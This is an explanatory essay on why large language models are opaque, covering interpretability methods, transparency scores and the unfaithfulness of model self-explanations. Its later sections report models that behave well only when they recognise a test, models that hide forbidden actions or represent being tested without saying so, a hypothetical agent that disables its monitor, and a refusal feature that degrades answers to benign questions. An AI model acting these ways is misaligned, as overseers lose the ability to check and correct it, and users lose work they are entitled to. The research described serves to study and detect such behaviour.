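# The opacity of modern AI systems and its appeal to users who cannot evaluate them

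## What it means to call an AI system opaque

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce more text. People call these models opaque, or "black boxes", because a user can see the question and the answer but not how the model got from one to the other. The models' makers understand this only somewhat better. Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why an AI application gives a certain output for a given input.

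People still use opaque AI systems, often for questions whose answers they cannot check. One hypothesis is that the opacity is part of the appeal, especially for people who know least about AI. Testing this requires defining opacity fairly precisely and distinguishing between several attitudes that people commonly call "trust".

### How a language model comes to behave as it does

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A tax program, for example, has a line that sets the rate for each income band, and if the result is wrong, someone can find that line and fix it. A language model has no such lines. It is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its own weights, adds them up, and passes the result on. The weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output.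 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that training also produces the model's features, which no engineer codes by hand. Features are the properties of the input or task that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French".

Training starts from random parameters. A training program takes a passage of real text, say "The capital of France is", and has the model compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Suppose the model gives the true continuation, "Paris", a probability p of 0.25. The program scores this prediction with the loss, −ln p, which is 1.39 here. It then uses calculus to find, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and moves the parameter a tiny step that way. Next time "Paris" may get 0.30, for a loss of 1.20. The program repeats this process on many other passages. The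 *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly documented model whose first phase of training used 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code to set 16 billion parameters. Later phases train the model on examples of good answers, on pairs of answers in which one is better, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The targets change from phase to phase, but each phase still works by making small changes to the parameters.

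To answer a question, the model runs the same calculation on the user's text. The program picks one token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 rounds. The program usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

Nobody wrote the rules that a model follows. People choose the network's design, the data and the training targets, and companies often place written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text, but even those instructions work only through the parameters. Reading the parameters would not tell a person why the model said "Paris", and reading Instella-MoE's 16 billion at one per second would take about 500 years. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) lists 284 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which would take about 9,000 years to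 read at the same rate.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The usual definition comes from the philosophy of science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge.) The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind. Scientists write the equations of a climate model, for example, but the computer then does far more arithmetic than any group of people could follow. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, apply the definition to machine learning, where the problem is worse because there are no hand-written equations to start from, and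 the weights are too numerous for anyone to monitor as they adjust or to inspect easily afterwards.

Under this definition, a system is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time. It can be opaque to a customer and much less so to the engineer who built it, and it can be less opaque to the customer next month if she reads up on it. A single unknown element is enough to make a system opaque, provided the element is relevant, so a gearbox is opaque to most drivers.

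Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys unclear about which elements are relevant and sets out a dilemma. If the process is divided into a few large steps, a scientist can know them all, so the process is not opaque. Dividing it into single additions gives too many steps to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart thinks that is too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

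Language models bear Beisbart out, I'd add, if one imagines a checker with unlimited patience.

An AI system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person does not know its relevant workings, which are those that explain why it gave one answer rather than another and let the person predict where it will go wrong. Checking the arithmetic is not enough, because someone with the model's parameters could spend several lifetimes confirming that every multiplication was correct, and the answer could still be false.

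### Three sources, three remedies

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring, each with a different cause. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the person cannot read it. The third comes from machine learning itself, which finds solutions by adjusting a huge number of quantities at once, in a way that does not match how people reason.

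Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and it recommends paracetamol instead. The company has not published which medical texts it trained the model on, or the system prompt's instructions for health questions. Disclosure would solve that problem, whether voluntary, required by law or made to an auditor. But even if the company published everything, she would not know how to interpret it. She may not even know that the program draws its answers from probabilities and that asking again might bring a different one. Teaching would help her, as would an expert who read the documents for her. Even an engineer at the company, with full access and training, could not trace how billions of multiplications produced "paracetamol". Solving that problem would require either a simpler system or interpretability research, which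 tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings and has so far only partly succeeded.

The remedies for opacity are not interchangeable, which is why *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on Humphreys and Burrell, ties the choice of policy to the source of the opacity. The essay also treats Burrell's last form, opacity from scale, as a variant of Humphreys's notion. That seems right for his *essential* opacity, but his plain definition covers all three of Burrell's forms, because it depends only on whether a person knows the workings, not on why she doesn't. Secrecy shuts out outsiders, illiteracy shuts out laypeople, and scale shuts out everyone. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) makes the last point about language models, noting that at present neither users nor engineers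 can survey the steps to an output in real time.

### How much the companies disclose

Secrecy is the easiest of the three to measure, because one can count what a company has made public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition of an index that began in 2023, does this for 13 companies using 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Two are relevant to the woman's question: whether the company names its main sources of licensed data, and whether it discloses the default system prompt. The researchers ask each company for a report, gather the information themselves if it doesn't provide one, score the information, and let the company respond.

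| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM the highest score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney the lowest, 14 each. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

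Some of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from changes in how the scores were measured. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored low (DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and the two that scored 14). The other nine average about 49, so the four additions account for roughly half the drop. The earlier rise should also be discounted, because much of it came from reports in which companies disclosed information at the researchers' request. In 2025, only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to write one, down from 74% the year before.

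Some companies, however, became less transparent. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Releasing open weights, which means letting anyone download a model's parameters, does not guarantee transparency. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all do this, and all score in the bottom half of the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The index also measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean that anyone at IBM can explain a particular answer.

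### The process and the product

Opacity concerns how a system produces an answer, which is separate from whether a person can check that answer. People can sometimes check an answer from an opaque system, and they may be unable to check one from a system whose workings are understood.

A language model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language. A proof checker, a program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic, can then accept or reject the proof even if nobody knows how the model found it, though someone still has to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. The workings of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are also opaque, but biologists can compare its predictions with measured structures, and a high fraction have been highly accurate. Humphreys mentions an older version of the issue, in which philosophers have long disputed whether the user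 of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to know that the display shows something real.

A medical rule might give a patient one point for high blood pressure, one for diabetes and two for being over 75, and recommend a blood thinner at two points or more. Doctors use rules much like this. The patient can follow every step and add up the points in her head. But she cannot check whether the advice is good, because the evidence is in the records of thousands of other patients. She can't tell from her own case either, because if she takes the drug and never has a stroke, she may not have had one without it.

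The woman with the sore back can neither see how the chatbot reached its answer nor test the answer, so she has to judge it by something else, perhaps the company's name or how sure the reply sounds. A pharmacist could check the same reply in a minute. Checkability, like opacity, therefore depends on the person, and the hypothesis about who finds opaque systems attractive is about people in the woman's position.

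### Knowing, wanting, believing and doing

"She trusts the chatbot" could mean several things, and studies of AI users measure them separately.

AI literacy is objective knowledge about AI. Researchers measure it with a test because people may badly misjudge their own knowledge. AI receptivity is willingness to use AI or to have it do a task. People can be receptive to AI without believing it is accurate. For example, a student may have a chatbot write his essay to save time, even though he thinks it writes badly. Trust is the belief or attitude that a system will perform well. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whether or not one trusts it. A doctor may trust a diagnostic system but never rely on it because her hospital forbids its use. A clerk whose employer requires him to follow a program's decisions relies on it daily, even if he doesn't trust it at all. AI literacy doesn't determine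 receptivity, trust or reliance. An engineer who knows how language models fail might avoid them for that reason, or use them constantly because she knows which tasks are safe.

Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny, which leads to overreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. It requires error detection, the ability to flag wrong outputs more often than right ones.

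How much someone relies on a system is little evidence of whether they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and two users each accept 90. The first rejects exactly the ten wrong answers. The second rejects ten at random, which on average removes nine right answers and one wrong one, and so acts on nine wrong answers. Both users might report the same trust on a questionnaire, and their rate of reliance, measured from a log of their clicks, would be the same.

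## Why the people who build large models cannot fully explain them

An engineer at an AI company can look up any number inside the company's model and rerun a puzzling answer as often as she likes, which is more access than biologists have to a brain. Yet she could not fully explain why the chatbot recommended paracetamol to the woman with the sore back.

### What the engineers know exactly

The engineers know the network's architecture because they chose the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and how the layers connect. They know the training objective, such as the −ln p loss for predicting the next token, because they wrote it. They also have the value of every parameter.

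Nobody at the company that builds a large model can read off what its parameters compute together. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They wrote in the summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each unit does simple arithmetic, but not why that arithmetic leads to the behaviour people see. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap to training, which produces mechanisms that no developer designed. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer these mechanisms.

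The gap matters when someone asks about untested cases. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the model will ever recommend ibuprofen to someone who takes lisinopril. In a tax program she could look up the rule, but with the model she can only ask the question in many wordings and count the bad answers. If 10,000 wordings produce none, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for questions drawn the same way as hers. She learns little about how the model would answer a user who writes in Welsh or first pastes in a 40-page medical record. If she understood the mechanism, she could reason about those cases too.

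### Too many neurons, with several jobs each

The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has 27 billion parameters and about 1.3 million units, which researchers call neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons the model needs on each token by switching off the most weakly active ones until the loss had risen by 2.9%. About 286,000 had to stay on. Explaining a short answer of about 400 tokens would therefore mean accounting for more than 100 million neuron contributions.

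Many neurons in a large model seem to have several meanings, which makes the model harder to understand than its size alone might. A phone book can have a million entries and still be easy to use because each entry means one thing. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014 that early researchers studied piece by piece, one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and someone who sees it activate can't tell which of its meanings applies.

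The connections between layers also make a model hard to explain. In a language model, every layer reads from a shared running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. A neuron's output in the fifth layer can therefore affect the sixth layer, the fortieth or both. Each layer also has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The advice about ibuprofen depends on a drug name that the woman may have typed 30 words earlier, and some head has to carry that information forward. Researchers can switch a component off to see what changes, but other components often make up for the loss. This effect, called self-repair, can make a component look less important than it was.

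### Three features in two dimensions

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes it as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. An activation is the number a neuron outputs for a given input. The smallest useful example is a network with two neurons that represents three features.

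Let the features be "this text is in French", "this text is a recipe" and "this text contains computer code". The two neurons' activations mark a point on a plane, with the first neuron as the horizontal axis and the second as the vertical. The network gives each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)
Recipe = (−0.5, 0.87)
Code = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a text's features by adding up their arrows. It reads a feature back by multiplying each coordinate of the resulting point by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adding the two products. Multiplying an arrow by itself this way gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the others gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees.

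| Features in the text | French reads | Recipe reads | Code reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| French only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and recipe | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The negative numbers in the first row cause no error, because networks commonly set negative numbers to zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, the right answer. For the French recipe, however, each feature present reads only 0.5. A later neuron that receives only the French reading will respond the same way to a French recipe as to a text in which French is present at half strength. When all three features are present, the arrows cancel, and the stored point is the same as for a text with none of them.

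Whether the third feature is worth the interference depends on how rare the features are. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only about 3 texts in 10,000, but if each appeared in half of all texts, two or more would appear together in half of all texts. Real models also have far more dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, two arrows picked at random typically overlap by about 0.016 instead of 0.5, so a network can hold many more features than neurons before the interference becomes serious.

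The example also produces polysemantic neurons. The second neuron is at 0.87 for a recipe and −0.87 for code, while the first is negative for both. A researcher who studied the neurons one at a time would find their activity confusing, even though each feature is represented consistently along its own direction.

### Unmixing the features

If superposition is right, the thing to do is find the arrows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose. They run the language model on a large body of text and record the activations at one layer, which gives a list of numbers h for every token. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list, z = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original as ĥ = Vz + c. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this sum small:

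|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises having many entries of z active at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hold each column of V to a fixed length and treat it as a candidate for a feature's arrow. To label it, they collect the passages that most activate the matching entry of z, guess what the passages have in common, and test the guess by pushing the model's activations along the arrow and watching the output.

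For the French recipe, an ideal autoencoder would return 1, 1 and 0. Even in this tiny case, this kind of encoder can't always be right, because no single weighted sum gives 1 for French alone, 1 for a French recipe, 1 for French text with code, and 0 or less whenever French is absent. In large models, the error has turned out to be considerable. In 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*).

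Bricken and colleagues used autoencoders to extract many readable features from a one-layer language model. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that the method found curve detectors in InceptionV1 that researchers had missed when examining single neurons, and that it split polysemantic neurons into simpler components. Researchers have also used autoencoders to discover that a model represents whether it has facts about a given person or place, and to extract a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model.

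Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues there reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the reconstruction error "shows no signs of going away". They had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this proved mostly false. Attempts to make a model unlearn something also went badly. The researchers came to doubt their measurements too, because although a lower reconstruction error is better, nobody could say how low it must be for a person to understand the model. The usual summary scores often cannot show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, because autoencoders can also score well on an untrained network with random parameters.

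### Tracing a single answer

An autoencoder lists what a model represents at one layer but doesn't show how one representation leads to the next. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are meant to show this for one prompt at a time.

Researchers first train a stand-in for the model's neuron layers. Its features are like an autoencoder's, except that they predict a layer's output from its input. The researchers run the prompt, note which features are active, and hold fixed which tokens the attention heads draw on. Each feature's direct effect on a later one is then simply its activation times the weight of the connection between them. The researchers draw these effects as arrows in a graph from the prompt to the answer, with extra nodes for the stand-in's errors. They drop the weak arrows, group similar features, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in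 the real model.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the paper's attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento".

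The same researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, reports that the stand-in's top prediction for the next token matched the real model's in only about half of cases. The prompts were short, and a graph could take hours to interpret. Still, a graph can reveal that a model adds two numbers in one way but describes a different way when asked how it did so.

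Because the researchers hold attention fixed, the graphs also don't show why the heads attend to one token rather than another. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a behaviour that depends on this. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about chance. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature to reduce certain heads' attention to the correct answer. Turning down that refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

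This is among the best explanations of model behaviour so far. The researchers identified a cause, altered it, and the behaviour largely disappeared. Turning a feature down is very unlikely to add medical or chemical knowledge, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed to answer. But the researchers present the work as preliminary. It covers one behaviour of one older model on two-option questions, and nobody has explained a page of medical advice in the same way.

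### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Much of this machinery exists because researchers believed that neurons were hopelessly tangled. Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI and now at the AI start-up Goodfire, helped persuade them. In October 2026 he announced that he had been wrong. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his paper of about 26,000 words, proposes as a working hypothesis that neurons are not hopelessly tangled.

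Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that the two have in common, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Researchers had also seen a car feature appear to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition, with the car stored in a combination that later neurons would decode, but Cammarata found that no later neuron reads the combination. He also blames InceptionV1's design for much of the difficulty in interpreting its last layer, where almost no neuron had made sense. With newer design choices, and the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several, but they didn't pack unrelated things together.

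To one researcher, what remains unexplained in a model looks like a result of how it developed during training. He watched a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were arbitrary.

Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, produced the figures that drew the most attention. The audits count the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures are imprecise, because they depend on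 how weak an activation is included and on what counts as "one thing". For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

In November his colleagues published firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model, given only the description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Replacing a disabled neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

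These are real advances since 2023, with qualifications. The 95% is for telling passages from random text, and a passage about Colorado is surely easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. The 73% applies where the neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* provides similar evidence, since the new detectors it reports did not show up in single neurons.

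The sparsity result came from one model, so inneratom-ai tried the same test on 23. Larger models do need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but the number rises all the same:

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
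| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even in Goodfire's model, the figure of 8% for the share of active neurons kept by Tigges and colleagues' rule excludes a sub-network that handles every token. Including that sub-network's neurons raises the share to about 18%.

Other researchers were less impressed by the essay, which one admirer called the most important AI paper of the year. *Media Monitor* reports three replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but thinks it changes the big picture little. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable"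 too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata has said that some readers take his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### From labelled neurons to an explained behaviour

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are shares of different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can describe. Hilton's figure is for the workings of the whole model, and since there is no agreed unit for those, it is best read as an expert's judgement that the share is tiny. Both could be right, because knowing what each neuron does would not explain how the model produces a particular output.

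Even a small unexplained share adds up. If the audit's 2–4% held for the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needs, about 5,700 to 11,400 contributions to every token would have no explanation. The rare cases can also matter most. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally does something related to tornadoes instead, and an investigator looking for rare misbehaviour would need to account for such exceptions.

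The connections are a harder problem than the leftovers. A label like "Colorado" tells a researcher when a neuron fires, but the neuron's effect on the answer depends on which later components respond. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why researchers can't simply read this effect from the weights, even when every component has a clear meaning. All components communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them apart. For example, if one component writes along the French arrow and another reads along the recipe arrow, their connection is −0.5, whether or not the two are related. If French and recipes never occurred together, this connection would never have any effect, but in the weights it would still look like part of the mechanism. Anthropic's researchers had already seen many connections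 in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. To study the problem, Turner and colleagues went back to a language model with a single layer.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability to explain unexpected behaviour and, if possible, predict it. A description that predicts when a neuron fires on ordinary text is a start, but it may not hold on the unusual inputs that cause failures, where developers need it most.

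### Two laboratories narrow their aims

The two best-known industrial teams in the field have stopped making a complete account of a model their main goal. Google DeepMind's team did so first, in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters, in which a large model carries out a long task, writing pages of reasoning and using other software. They don't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, but they now prefer problems with a measurable result, so that they can tell whether they are fooling themselves. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

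On Anthropic's existing safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time. This result was misleading, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts, took the difference as the direction for "this is a test", and subtracted that direction from the activations during the tests. The rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The researchers did this without anything close to a full understanding of the model. Sparse autoencoders, despite all the work put into them, did no better than this subtraction.

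Anthropic's own team followed on 3 December 2026, seven weeks after Cammarata's essay. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes the team's change in priorities more to urgency than to disappointment. The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Developers currently monitor their models largely by reading what the models write, including the chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer. This method is becoming less dependable. Without writing out its reasoning, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

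Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to speed up a slow server, and the agent switches off the program that monitors it. The agent may have been clumsily finishing the job or avoiding oversight, and the record of its actions could look much the same either way. The company would have every parameter of the model, but its engineers could not simply read the cause from those numbers.

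Some newer tools address such questions directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in English, and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt list is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not write this. Because the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, a description can read well and still be wrong, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

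### Whether the mechanism was known all along

Some scholars think the premise of all this work is mistaken. Mysterianism is the view that humans cannot understand the human mind. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend this view to machines that people built. They say engineers know a network's structure because they designed it, and also know its purpose and the mathematical function they built it to approximate. A network does behave in ways nobody can predict or control, but so do pendulums and databases. The paper concludes that "understanding" isn't a technical term in these discussions and that talk of mystery helps to sell AI.

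It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive when people say AI is opaque, but people who say it can be understood may have one too, and a commercial motive doesn't make a claim false. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, counts opacity among the reasons companies keep AI out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work, so opacity can also hurt sales. Goodfire has a business interest in readable networks, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring it or working with it.

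The charge about the word "understanding" is stronger, and the way to meet it is to say what there is to understand. In the experiment with the 129 questions there were at least four things:

| What one might understand | In the experiment | Who understands it |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine runs | The arithmetic in each layer | The engineers, exactly |
| What training aimed at | Predicting text, then giving answers that score well | The engineers, exactly |
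| What the trained model does | Accuracy falls to 48.1% after a hint of harm | Anyone who tests it, for the inputs tested |
| How it does so | A refusal feature lowers attention to the right answer | Researchers, in part, after an investigation |

Guest and colleagues are right about the first two rows and fairly criticize people who ignore them. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where the company publishes its interpretability research, opens with the statement that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Taken literally, that is false, because the arithmetic the models perform is known.

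Their argument doesn't apply to the other two rows. A training objective sets a target that the network only approximates, and people often want the misses explained. For example, no engineer specified that a hint of harm should make the model choose the wrong letter about half the time. The comparison with pendulums doesn't help much either. A double pendulum swings unpredictably, but a page of equations shows which quantities matter and why long forecasts fail, and nobody has an equivalent for a language model. Mysterianism is the wrong name for this ordinary ignorance, because research can reduce it and in a few narrow cases already has.

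For the paracetamol answer, an engineer could fill in the first two rows immediately and the third by asking the model the woman's question a few thousand times, but could not fill in most of the fourth.

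## Why a model's own account of its reasoning is not a full explanation

The woman with the sore back can ask the chatbot why it recommended paracetamol. It will probably reply, correctly, that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of lisinopril, and that the two drugs together can harm the kidneys. Because it answers so readily, the chatbot may not seem opaque to her.

### An explanation is more generated text

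The chatbot produces the explanation the same way it produced the recommendation. The program adds the user's "why?" to the end of the conversation, and the model continues the text. The model has no log of the calculation behind the recommendation. Its attention heads give it access to some traces of that calculation, but nothing guarantees that the explanation reports them correctly.

Suppose a pharmacist had written the same recommendation, and someone had pasted it into the conversation as the chatbot's own. The model's calculation depends only on its parameters and the text of the conversation, so it would be exactly as likely to give any particular explanation as if it had written the recommendation itself. It might write "I suggested paracetamol because of your lisinopril" even though the suggestion came from the pharmacist.

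A model's account of its reasoning is also unlikely to mention chance. If the model gave "paracetamol" a probability of 70% and another remedy 30%, the user read "paracetamol" partly because the random draw selected it.

Training does little to make a model's explanations match the computation that produced its answers. The model learns from explanations that people wrote about their own thinking, and later training rewards explanations that graders score highly. A grader can judge whether an explanation is clear and medically sound, but normally can't see whether it matches the computation.

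### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers can rarely compare a model's explanation with its mechanism. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did so for a simple sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using attribution graphs, which trace how one feature affects the next. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95.

The graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the sum roughly. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This works as long as the rough estimate is within 5 of the correct sum.

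To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also found the last-digit feature active outside arithmetic, when the model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model gave 1998 instead, which is good evidence that the feature's label is correct.

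When then asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, in which people carry the one, but it learned to do sums by whatever method lowered the loss. The model need not have been lying, since nothing in the experiment suggests that it could have described its real method and chose not to.

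This is only one sum in one model from 2024, but it shows that a fluent, sensible explanation of a correct answer can be wrong about how the model reached it. The paper argues that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents its internal process, so it may not be acceptable for doctors to rely on that reasoning to follow the model's thinking, as some researchers had hoped they could.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

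The model's explanation that it carried the one came after the answer, so it can't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes first, and each of its tokens becomes input for what follows, so it can affect the answer. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, so it may be unable to finish a long calculation in that space, just as a person may be unable to multiply two six-digit numbers in her head. Writing down the intermediate results lets the model use them later.

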